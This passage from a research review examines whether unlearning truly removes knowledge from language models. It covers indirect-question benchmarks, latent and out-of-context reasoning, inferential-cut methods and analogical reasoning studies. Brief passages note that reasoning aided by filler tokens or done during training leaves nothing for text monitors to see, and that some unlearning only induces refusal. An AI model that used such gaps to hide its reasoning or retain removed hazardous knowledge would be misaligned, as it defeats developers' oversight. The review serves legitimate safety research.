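| Eliminating an alternative (A or B; not A; so B) | 34.9 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Recognising the same thing under another name | 39.8 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Finding what two things have in common | 69.4 | 87.9 | 72.5 |

Suppose the model had answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with task vector, it would answer 29% of the chained questions correctly, but 58% of those that require reasoning from a negated consequence. Earlier benchmarks with indirect questions mostly used chains, so they would not have shown this difference.

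Each method has different weak points, which can vary between models. RMU's scores range from 6.8 to 87.9 on this model, but only from 10.8 to 31.5 on the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer who tested one form of question on one model would learn little about other forms or other models.

The negative scores are a reason for caution. Attention shifting raised accuracy on rule questions by more than half, although unlearning can't have taught the model any facts. Accuracy must therefore depend on more than the facts the model knows, such as how readily it answers a certain kind of question.

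A model may be able to answer some questions without the forgotten fact. One of Qian and colleagues' Harry Potter questions includes the premises that any student of Dumbledore's learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can conclude that this person is not his student. If many questions about negated consequences are like this one, low forget quality on them reflects the model's intact ability to reason rather than leaked knowledge.

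A high forget quality can also mislead. One of the methods halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general reasoning test. A model with that much damage will fail many indirect questions even if it still has the facts.

### Inference or a surviving association?

In the family example, the forgotten fact is the conclusion, and the danger is that the model infers it. In many indirect questions, the forgotten fact is instead a premise. For instance, Qian and colleagues describe a question about the continent where a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. The forgotten fact is that he was a citizen of France, which the question must not mention.

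A model that answers "Europe" has not reconstructed the forgotten fact that he was French. It may still have that fact in its weights and use it without stating it, which would be residue. Or it may connect the man with Europe in another way, perhaps because his name often appears near other European names. Qian and colleagues had a language model check that each question breaks down into the intended facts, but this does not show what steps the unlearned model takes.

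The same problem affects tests of reasoning in models from which nothing has been removed. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model whose training text often put her name next to "United States", the correct answer, can get it right without knowing when she was born or where the Games took place that year. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

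Invented facts avoid such shortcuts, because no earlier text connects them. Early results were poor. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, trained models on one invented person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year. The main model, which had 13 billion parameters, gave the second person's birth year correctly 5% of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. When both facts were in the prompt, it was right every time.

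*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that part of this failure comes from how the models learned the facts. The same models could combine two invented facts without writing out the step in between when both facts had appeared in the same training document. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their ordinary training. For example, a model trained on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language without first writing "Python".

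In unlearning, the facts that support a removed one usually come from ordinary training, so experiments in which both facts are new may underestimate what a model can infer.

With ordinary facts, models could again use shortcuts, a risk Greenblatt tried to limit in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The questions connect facts that seldom occur together. For example, one might ask for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches a composer's age at death. The question templates allow enough different answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly, which is hard to explain by association alone.

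Gemini 3 Pro reached that score with the numbers from 1 to 300 written out after the question, and scored 46% without them. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so they seem to help by letting the model do more computation before it responds. Someone monitoring the text for signs of reasoning would find only the list of numbers.

### Working out a hidden fact from scattered hints

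A removed fact may also leave indirect traces in many documents, none of which implies it on its own. Inferring the fact from these traces is the inductive kind of out-of-context reasoning, and *Connecting the Dots* (June 2024) is the main study of it. Each experiment has a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city. The researchers generate thousands of training examples that depend on z, train a model on them, and then ask the model a different kind of question, which it can answer only if it has worked out z.

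The experiment in which GPT-3.5 identified "City 50337" as Paris from its distances to other cities is one of five tasks:

- Cities: asked what the unnamed cities were, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over five cities.
- Coins: the model saw the results of coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. The answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities that the models gave to each bias were enough to tell which coin 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 had seen.
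- Functions: the model saw single inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14. It could write a definition of most of the simple ones but struggled when a function combined multiplication and addition.
- Mixed functions: the examples came from two functions at once, without names to tell them apart. The model usually failed to identify the pair, though it did better than the researchers' baseline.
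- Parity: each example revealed only whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even. The model gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both models were tested on. Putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt worked less well than training on thousands of them. The researchers conclude that the models probably inferred the hidden values during training, not when they answered. If so, the inference leaves no written record that a developer could monitor.

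The Paris result is less like reconstruction than it may seem, because nobody had removed GPT-3.5's knowledge of Paris. The model already knew where the city was and what people eat there, so it only had to find which known city matched the distances. If a developer had removed that knowledge, the distances would still identify a point on the map, but not the city's name or its food.

The functions are a closer parallel, because GPT-3.5 also learned unusual ones, such as adding 883, which it is unlikely to have seen often. It therefore had to construct a definition rather than recognise a familiar one. But the definition needed only one operation and one number, and the training examples were all about that function, whereas any hints that a filter missed would be mixed in with vast amounts of unrelated text. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences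 in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning.

### Out-of-context reasoning since 2024

Evans (2026), in the guide *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, explains that a model may do out-of-context reasoning while it computes its answer or, in the inductive case, partly during training. Evans writes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model has reasoned or only memorised the answer, and recommends using examples that are very unlikely to occur in the training data.

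*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises two of several 2025 experiments in which models drew conclusions about themselves. Models trained on examples of insecure code could describe their code as insecure, although nobody had told them it was. Models trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if they were living in the nineteenth century.

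The bird names show that little material may be needed to bring out a broad pattern. However, the models had already been trained on a great deal of text about the nineteenth century, so training on the names made them use knowledge they had and did not replace anything missing.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can infer the best explanation for what they observe. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed GPT-4o a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies itself, and asked what its name was and how it behaves.

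GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin after seeing the German replies, but it had trouble with the other two names. Seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Training on a description therefore did not always enable GPT-4o to recognise examples of what was described, even with only three chatbots to choose from.

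A model that draws conclusions in this way can also draw false ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five models that correct inferences and invented facts come from the same mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not they are related. For example, a model might learn about several people who live in France, speak French and happen to play chess. If it is then told that someone else lives in France, it may conclude that this person speaks French, which is probably right, and also plays chess, which it has no good reason to infer. The two conclusions would look alike to someone trying to recover removed knowledge.

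### Why none of this is analogy yet

In all these experiments, the remaining facts are about the same things as the missing fact. Xavier connects Camila to Wyatt, every distance is measured from the hidden city, and every input and output belongs to the function the model has to define. An analogy may have no such links, only relations in the source that resemble those in the target.

The family rules come nearest to analogy. A model that has learned from other families how husbands, fathers and children are related carries that pattern over to a new case when it applies it to Camila. But "father" means the same in every family, so the model doesn't have to match the relations in one family to those in another. It also doesn't have to notice where the pattern stops fitting, because the experiments treat the rule as exact. A model that always deduced correctly that Camila's child is Wyatt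 might therefore still fail at these two steps, matching and correction.

The functions task could test analogy if it were redesigned. Researchers could teach a model how one quantity depends on several others, then describe in different terms a second system that works slightly differently. They would ask for the second system's rule without giving any of its inputs or outputs. To succeed, the model would have to recognise the resemblance, match the quantities and adjust the rule for the difference.

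## What it costs to remove the supporting knowledge as well

If a model can infer a removed fact from other facts, a developer who wants it gone has to remove some of those other facts too, and most of them are harmless. In Wu and colleagues' family network, even the best method lost almost a quarter of the other facts while removing most of what supported a single relation. Researchers have since found ways to remove fewer supporting facts, and have tried to work out why unlearning damages knowledge it was not meant to remove.

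### Breaking every chain at the lowest cost

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts, or DUMIC. The method treats a fact as a link between two things and looks for other chains of facts that connect them. Anna may be linked to her granddaughter Clara through her son Ben, because Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father. Another chain may run through Anna's husband George, who is Ben's father. Both chains end with the fact that Ben is Clara's father, so removing that fact breaks both.

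To find such chains in a model, DUMIC asks it for facts about Anna, then about each person it has named, and continues until it reaches Clara. The model may not name everyone it associates with Anna, so DUMIC also reads likely names from its internal activations. Another language model then rejects chains that connect the two people without supporting the target fact. Finally, DUMIC looks for a set of facts, S, that contains at least one fact from every remaining chain and has the lowest possible

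cost(S) = Σ c(t), summed over the facts t in S

where c(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. If the confidence is 0.9 that Anna is Ben's mother and 0.8 that Ben is Clara's father, removing Ben's link to Clara costs 0.8. Sparing it would mean removing Anna's link to Ben, at 0.9, and a fact about George as well.

Confidence is a stand-in for usefulness here. It is easy to measure, but a doctor or an engineer may still need a fact in which the model has low confidence.

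To measure the effect of unlearning, Wang and colleagues rate each chain P by its weakest fact, since the inference needs all of them:

C(P) = min of c(t) over the facts t in P

If the model answers any of the chain's facts wrongly after unlearning, the chain counts as broken and scores 1. Otherwise,

score(P) = (C(P) before − C(P) after) / (C(P) before)

Suppose the confidence in Anna's link to Ben stays at 0.9 and the confidence in Ben's link to Clara drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but the model still answers both questions correctly. The chain's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so its score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A method's effectiveness is the average, over all targets, of each target's average chain score.

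### What the cheapest cut saves

The researchers tested DUMIC on the Harry Potter novels with two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. For each model they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. They also asked about 30 facts near each target that played no part in its chains, and counted how many answers stayed the same. These are the results for NPO combined with training on retained facts:

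| Facts removed | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: nearby answers kept | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Targets and all supports found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

On Gemma, removing all the supporting facts meant unlearning 639 facts instead of 100. This broke nearly every chain but changed four out of five answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut required unlearning only 232 facts and spared most nearby knowledge, but it left many chains intact. On Qwen, the minimum cut was a much better compromise.

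Most of this damage would not show up on a broad exam like MMLU. Removing all supports left Gemma's MMLU score at 0.748, against 0.760 before any unlearning. With plain gradient ascent, which does not train on retained facts, the same removal changed every nearby answer and cut Gemma's score on a written reasoning test from 0.814 to zero. Its MMLU score was still 0.738. The MMLU test only compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which may be why the score stayed high.

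Unlearning only the targets was also imprecise. The targets do not belong to the chains, so a perfectly precise method would score 0 on effectiveness. The 0.387 on Gemma came from damage to neighbouring facts, and unlearning more material causes more of this damage. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set on Qwen to 236 examples, the size of the minimum-cut set, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716. About half of the minimum cut's advantage on Qwen therefore came from unlearning more material, and the rest from choosing the right supports.

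DUMIC became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average over five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search found a smaller share of the chains for the added targets. The search was incomplete even with 100 targets. On Gemma, it yielded 1,376 usable chains, while a graph the researchers built from the novels' text yielded 2,794. A hazardous capability also draws on many more facts than the 200 tested here, which all came from one series of novels.

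### Broken chains and failed inferences

Effectiveness measures whether the chains are broken. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model could still infer the targets, so a score of 0.583 does not mean that inference fails 58% of the time. As with Wu and colleagues' recall, a high score can still leave a way to deduce the target. A target with nine of its ten chains broken can score 0.9, although a model might never use the chain that survives. A wrong multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence that a supporting fact has been removed, because retraining in Deeb and Roger's experiments brought back most of the facts that had seemed to be gone.

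DUMIC also needs a list of chains, each connecting one end of the missing fact to the other, but the source of an analogy need not mention either end. Dijkstra's algorithm resembles Prim's, breadth-first search, which explores a network one step further out at a time, and the way water spreads from a tap through empty pipes at a steady speed. Following facts outwards from Dijkstra's algorithm might lead to Prim's, which textbooks discuss alongside it, but is unlikely to lead to water in pipes. Any of these sources might be enough to rebuild the algorithm, and no finite list of chains covers them all.

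### How far the damage spreads

Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of subjects other than the one targeted. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made two models unlearn 50 passages at a time. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned by gradient ascent, its perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the targeted passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages about different subjects. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for the targeted passages, 3.6 for the same subject and 2.9 for different subjects.

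Gradient ascent is the harshest of the common methods. With NPO and a third method, perplexity rose no more than 1.65-fold even on the targeted passages, so they caused less damage but also less forgetting. The order was the same for all three methods. Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the targeted passages were to the others. A developer could use such predictions to compare forget sets before trying any.

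*GONE* (2026) describes a method designed to preserve the facts surrounding a target, but it too reduces the model's accuracy on those closely connected to the target.

Real requests may also combine removed and retained knowledge, which most benchmarks test separately. Hu and colleagues joined pairs of questions into single prompts for *BLUR*, which they also used to test relearning. In one, they ask what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from a different series of novels. A model never trained on Harry Potter could still answer the part about Iorek.

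The unlearned models often failed to answer a retained question when it followed one about the removed subject. The researchers measured how much of the wording of the original model's answer to the retained question reappeared in the unlearned models' answers. After unlearning Harry Potter with NPO, the share was 0.30 when the retained question stood alone and 0.15 when it followed a question about Harry. On a benchmark about famous people, mixing the questions reduced the share to about a third. Part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once, which can't be ruled out because there is no matching score for the original model on the mixed questions.

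### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Researchers often blame entanglement for the damage unlearning does, but they use the word both for knowledge that shares internal representations in a network and for facts with many connections to one another. Both are hard to vary without changing something else too. For example, if unlearning biology does more damage than unlearning film trivia, the cause could be entanglement or some other difference between the two sets of text.

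In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied only the model, keeping the text and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the technique that Shilov and colleagues had designed to concentrate biology in a reserved part of the network. They varied the share of training steps that used the technique from none to all, and did not delete the reserved part afterwards. The larger that share, the further apart the models' representations of biology and other subjects were.

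The researchers made all six models unlearn biology and compared them at the same level of forgetting. With two of the three methods, the loss on other subjects rose only about a quarter as much in the most disentangled models as in the ordinary one. With the third, it rose only 1.3 times as much in the ordinary model as in the most disentangled ones, and the margins of error overlapped. The damage was greater in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in more distant subjects, because these three are closer to biology and the methods did nothing to protect them.

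This is good evidence that shared representations cause some of the damage, though Wybitul and colleagues point out that changing the training may have altered other properties of the models too. The damage also depends on more than the subject, since models trained on the same articles differed in how difficult unlearning was. But to get this benefit, a developer has to label the unwanted material before training, and could then filter it out instead. Separating the representations also leaves all the premises in the model, so a model that stores the facts about Anna's family in one place can still work out who Clara's grandmother is.

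Connections between facts have a less consistent effect. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, linked characters in the Harry Potter novels who appear in the same chapters, and US senators who appear in the same Wikipedia articles. They then gave each question x a score for how well connected the people and things it mentions are:

score(x) = Σ f(n) · 0.85^h(n)

where f(n) is how often the question mentions n, and h(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry once, and once a character two links away from any central figure, scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

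Before unlearning, four models of up to 13 billion parameters answered well-connected questions more accurately, with correlations from +0.39 to +0.51. What happened next depended on the unlearning method:

- After *Who's Harry Potter*, which trains a model to give generic answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, from +0.16 to +0.33.
- After gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers, they became negative, from −0.14 to −0.25.

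Shah and colleagues think generic answers hide the facts but leave the connections between them intact. Gradient ascent changes the weights, and a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so it is damaged each time the method targets one of them. Under gradient ascent, the model also invented answers to well-connected questions more often.

The reversal held for every model and both subjects, but it is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. The score also depends on the wording of the question as well as the fact, because naming more people raises the score and gives the model more clues. Still, well-connected knowledge was the easiest to lose with gradient ascent, which counts against the view that it is always the hardest to remove. This does little to help a developer who wants to keep the facts it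 is connected to.

### Can better methods ease the trade-off?

Some of the damage comes from the choice of training data. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* notes that the knowledge a developer wants to keep "cannot be enumerated", so the retain set has to mark the boundary of what to forget with well-chosen examples. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, its retain set included questions about the shuttle's earlier flights, the Columbia disaster, and unrelated things that share the shuttle's name, such as Challenger Deep in the Mariana Trench.

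An older dataset had no such examples. Before unlearning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 44% of the test questions about the shuttle that did not concern the disaster. When the model was trained on the older data, four of six unlearning methods reduced this to zero. Most of the methods also left the model unable to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

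With the new data, the JensUn++ method removed all 25 facts about the disaster, and the researchers could not recover them by asking backwards or indirectly. Accuracy on the retained questions fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. Most of the older methods also improved, but the researchers could still recover every fact after RMU.

This is the strongest evidence that precise removal is possible, but the facts involved are hard to infer. One indirect question is how many seconds into the flight the January 1986 disaster occurred. A model has to identify the disaster and then recall the number, which no other fact about the shuttle implies. The 25 facts are closer to the lengths of roads on a map than to Dijkstra's algorithm, which can be worked out by reasoning.

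Dual-use knowledge raises a harder problem. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses for 68 concepts, including encryption and automation. They trained models on both halves of each pair and then tried to remove the harmful half. Their main measure is

separation = (helpfulness on harmless questions) − (harmfulness on harmful ones)

On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did best among the unlearning methods, with 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31. A model trained only on the harmless half reached 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62. Much better separation is therefore achievable, but the unlearning methods did not achieve it. (The set leaves out the most dangerous subjects, and differences in writing style between the two halves may have made them easier to tell apart.)

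The comparison model learned the harmless uses of all 68 concepts without its harmfulness score rising. But it started as a chat model that already gave few harmful answers, so the low score does not show that it could not work out the harmful uses from the harmless ones.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses geometry to protect the harmless uses. A layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers h, by a matrix of weights W. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together capture most of the activity produced by harmless questions. The method allows only changes to W of the form

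ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. If h lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, and the layer's output for h stays exactly the same. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, protecting 95% of the activity used only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room for changes.

On Qwen3.5-4B, a version of the method that trains the model within these limits cut compliance with harmful requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, and the model still complied with every harmless request. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on those questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

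In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) leave the hazardous knowledge in the model and train the model to refuse more selectively. They intend this approach only for models whose weights stay with the developer.

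## How well language models reason by analogy

To rebuild missing knowledge by analogy, a model has to find a similar case in what it knows, transfer the right parts and notice what doesn't fit. Psychologists studied these steps in people long before language models existed, and researchers have adapted many of their theories and puzzles to test the models.

### What an analogy carries over

A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Many batteries and reservoirs are also cylindrical, but their shape is irrelevant to the analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) presents a theory of which similarities matter in an analogy. The theory describes a domain as a set of objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. An attribute, such as YELLOW(sun), describes one object, while a relation, such as REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun),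 connects two or more.

Suppose an analogy pairs the source objects b₁ and b₂ with the target objects t₁ and t₂. According to the theory, people then follow three rules:

- They drop attributes, so A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
- They try to keep relations, so R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- They prefer relations that other relations tie together, so R′(R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₁, b₂)) becomes R′(R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₁, t₂)), where R′ might be "causes".

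Gentner calls the last rule systematicity. It explains why someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, but not that it is hotter. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets. They revolve around it because it is heavier, while its heat has no effect on their orbits.

Gentner's other example is that heat is like water. People may know that a vessel holds water and has a lid, and that water flows out if the vessel has a hole. They carry over the second fact because it links a cause to an effect, and they conclude that heat escapes through gaps in a house.

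The rules depend only on how the knowledge is structured. They predict which conclusions an analogy will suggest to people, but not whether those conclusions are true.

In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) divides analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. Retrieval brings a source to mind. Mapping aligns the source with the target and transfers what the target lacks. Evaluation checks whether the result is structurally consistent, whether it contradicts anything known about the target, and sometimes whether it serves the purpose of the analogy. The check for contradictions is weaker for a model that has lost its knowledge of the target, because it has fewer facts that a false conclusion could contradict.

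### People often miss the source

People most often fail at retrieval. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) showed this with a puzzle about a tumour. A doctor has rays that can destroy the tumour, but at that strength they also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. Weaker rays harm neither the tumour nor the tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet, and add up, only at the tumour.

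Participants first memorised three stories, supposedly for a memory test. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress with many roads leading to it. The roads are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they all reach the fortress at the same time. The other two stories had nothing to do with the puzzle.

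Some participants then received a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of 12 (92%) found the solution. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did, and perhaps one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well. In the earlier experiments, fewer than 10% of people who never read the story solved the puzzle.

In a further experiment, participants read only the fortress story. Even so, 43% found the solution before the hint and 76% after it. Some had worked on the tumour puzzle before reading the story, but this did not make them more likely to notice the connection.

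The hint did not specify which story to use or how that story resembled the puzzle. A user could give a model an equally vague hint. But the participants had only three stories to consider, and as Gick and Holyoak point out, nobody can go through everything they know this way.

Surface resemblance makes retrieval easier. In a study described in Gentner's 2025 article, people had to argue a point by drawing on popular films they had seen. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts are better at finding sources by their relations alone, at least in their own field.

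An analogy can also mislead. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, participants had to solve the fortress problem themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 later proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. This can't work, because the rays affect the healthy tissue on their path as much as the tumour. (The instructions asked for every idea, so the participants may not have believed in it.)

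### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023, Holyoak, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on analogy problems made from word pairs, grids of digits, strings of letters and short stories. In a typical letter problem, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm. GPT-3 matched or beat the average student on several kinds of problem, although nobody had trained it specifically for them. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its general training.

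Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in its training data. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) rewrote the letter problems with a made-up alphabet, which was included in the prompt. A solver who understands the relation "next letter" should be able to use it in any alphabet, but GPT-3 did worse with the made-up one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the criticism to three of the four kinds of problem and to two later models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the models with people recruited online:

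- On simple letter problems, people still did well when the alphabet was reordered or replaced with symbols, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder ones, both did poorly even with the normal alphabet.
- In the digit grids, the missing number had always been at the bottom right. Moving the gap made no difference to people but again sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either.
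- In the story problems, the order of the answer options influenced the models but not people. Rewording the stories also seemed to affect the models more.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets tested counting. Solving problems in a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time were bad at this. Webb and colleagues gave a newer version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did clearly worse. Almost half of its mistakes followed a different but valid rule, much like people's mistakes.

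The reply weakens the criticism, but its comparison varied more than the use of code. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which may also have helped. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could generally name the next and previous letter in the new alphabets. This makes difficulty in finding letters' positions a less convincing explanation for failures on the simplest problems, some of which require only the next letter.

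The dispute matters for removal because a model that reasons well only about familiar material would reason worst about the subjects its developer has removed. But all these models are old, with the newest dating from January 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested them without written reasoning, which is now routine.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether models solve letter-sequence problems by reasoning about relations or by using learned patterns. Neither answer would settle whether models can reconstruct removed knowledge, because these problems include both the source and the target, so the solver never has to search its memory for a source.

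### Finding a relation and applying it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to see where analogies fail. They used problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems for which the model could recall both facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair, so a wrong answer meant that the model had failed to use facts it could recall.

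One study tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the models answered correctly, their internal activations usually contained the relation between the person and the book, "author of". When they answered wrongly, the activations still contained facts about the individual people and books, but often not the relation.

Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers in two stages. They first replaced the opening pair with one that had worked in another problem with the same relation. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model, which suggests that the original pair had not conveyed the relation clearly enough. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's activations for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as". This corrected 26% to 38% of these, cases where the model had apparently found the relation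 but not transferred it to the new item. Together, the two stages corrected 50% to 62% of all the errors.

People usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it, but these models had trouble with both steps. The reported size of the second effect is somewhat inflated, because the researchers gave the result for the combination of layers that worked best. The models were also small and had to complete the sentence without writing out any reasoning.

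In these problems, the model has already learned who wrote *1984*, and the analogy only identifies which fact to retrieve. After successful removal, the model would have no such fact to retrieve and would have to construct the answer.

Lee and colleagues also gave chat versions of such models a source story and two others, one analogous to it and one that merely shared some of its vocabulary. For each layer, they compared the tokens in two stories and calculated

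alignment = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n)

where m and n are the numbers of tokens in the stories. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is more similar to the other than to any other token in the other story. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model chose correctly, the source was more closely aligned with the analogous story. When it chose wrongly, the source was often more closely aligned with the story that shared its vocabulary. Like people, these models could be misled by surface resemblance.

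### Larger models and less obvious analogies

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang et al., 2026) reviews earlier work in which models did as well as people on stories that were similar both on the surface and in structure. On stories from different settings, the models did poorly and often scored below chance. A model can score below chance when the wrong option looks more like the source story than the right one does.

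Khojasteh and colleagues had a language model break each story into events and describe them in general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "struggle". A separate program then matched the events of one story with those of another. The general descriptions consistently improved the results, which were as good as or better than those of language models that compared the stories directly. This suggests that part of the difficulty of reasoning by analogy is describing the cases at the right level of generality before matching them.

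More recent models do much better. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. The models scored 20 candidates for how well they matched a given story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one 89% of the time. Two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did so less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Some candidates resembled the given story only on the surface, so matching words would not have been enough. The paper does not report separate scores for close and distant analogies.

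Their title refers to a second task, finding parallel phrases in the Latin sermons of Augustine. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the 1-billion-parameter model's activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's rankings scored 0.93, while the model scored only 0.18 when prompted directly. But parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a ranking based on distance alone scored 0.98, so the probe may have picked up little more than position. The researchers had hidden position in the direct test by shuffling the phrases. On the stories, probing the small models worked no better than prompting them. These results give little sign that small models have a hidden ability to reason by analogy that further training could bring out.

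Choosing among 20 stories is still easier than finding a source unaided. Petersen and colleagues point out that tasks with a list of options remove the need for retrieval.

### Analogies between distant fields

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, tested whether models could find their own sources for analogies. They used three methods to get solutions to biomedical research problems from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, they simply asked for a solution. In the second, they asked the model to choose other fields and look for solutions there. The third, based on Gentner's theory, had two steps. The model first listed the objects in the problem and the relations between them, and found a problem in another field with some of the same relations. It then used this analogy to look for a solution.

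For example, a model compared locating the source of an electrical signal in the brain with locating an earthquake. In both cases, waves spread from a hidden source through uneven material to sensors outside. The analogy led the model to a seismology method that compares when the waves from two neighbouring earthquakes arrive at the same station.

Another language model judged whether each solution was new to the field, after consulting the relevant literature:

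| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a solution | 1.6% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Ask for one from another field | 21.6% | 27.2% | 37.9% |
| Find an analogy first | 50.4% | 58.8% | 68.8% |

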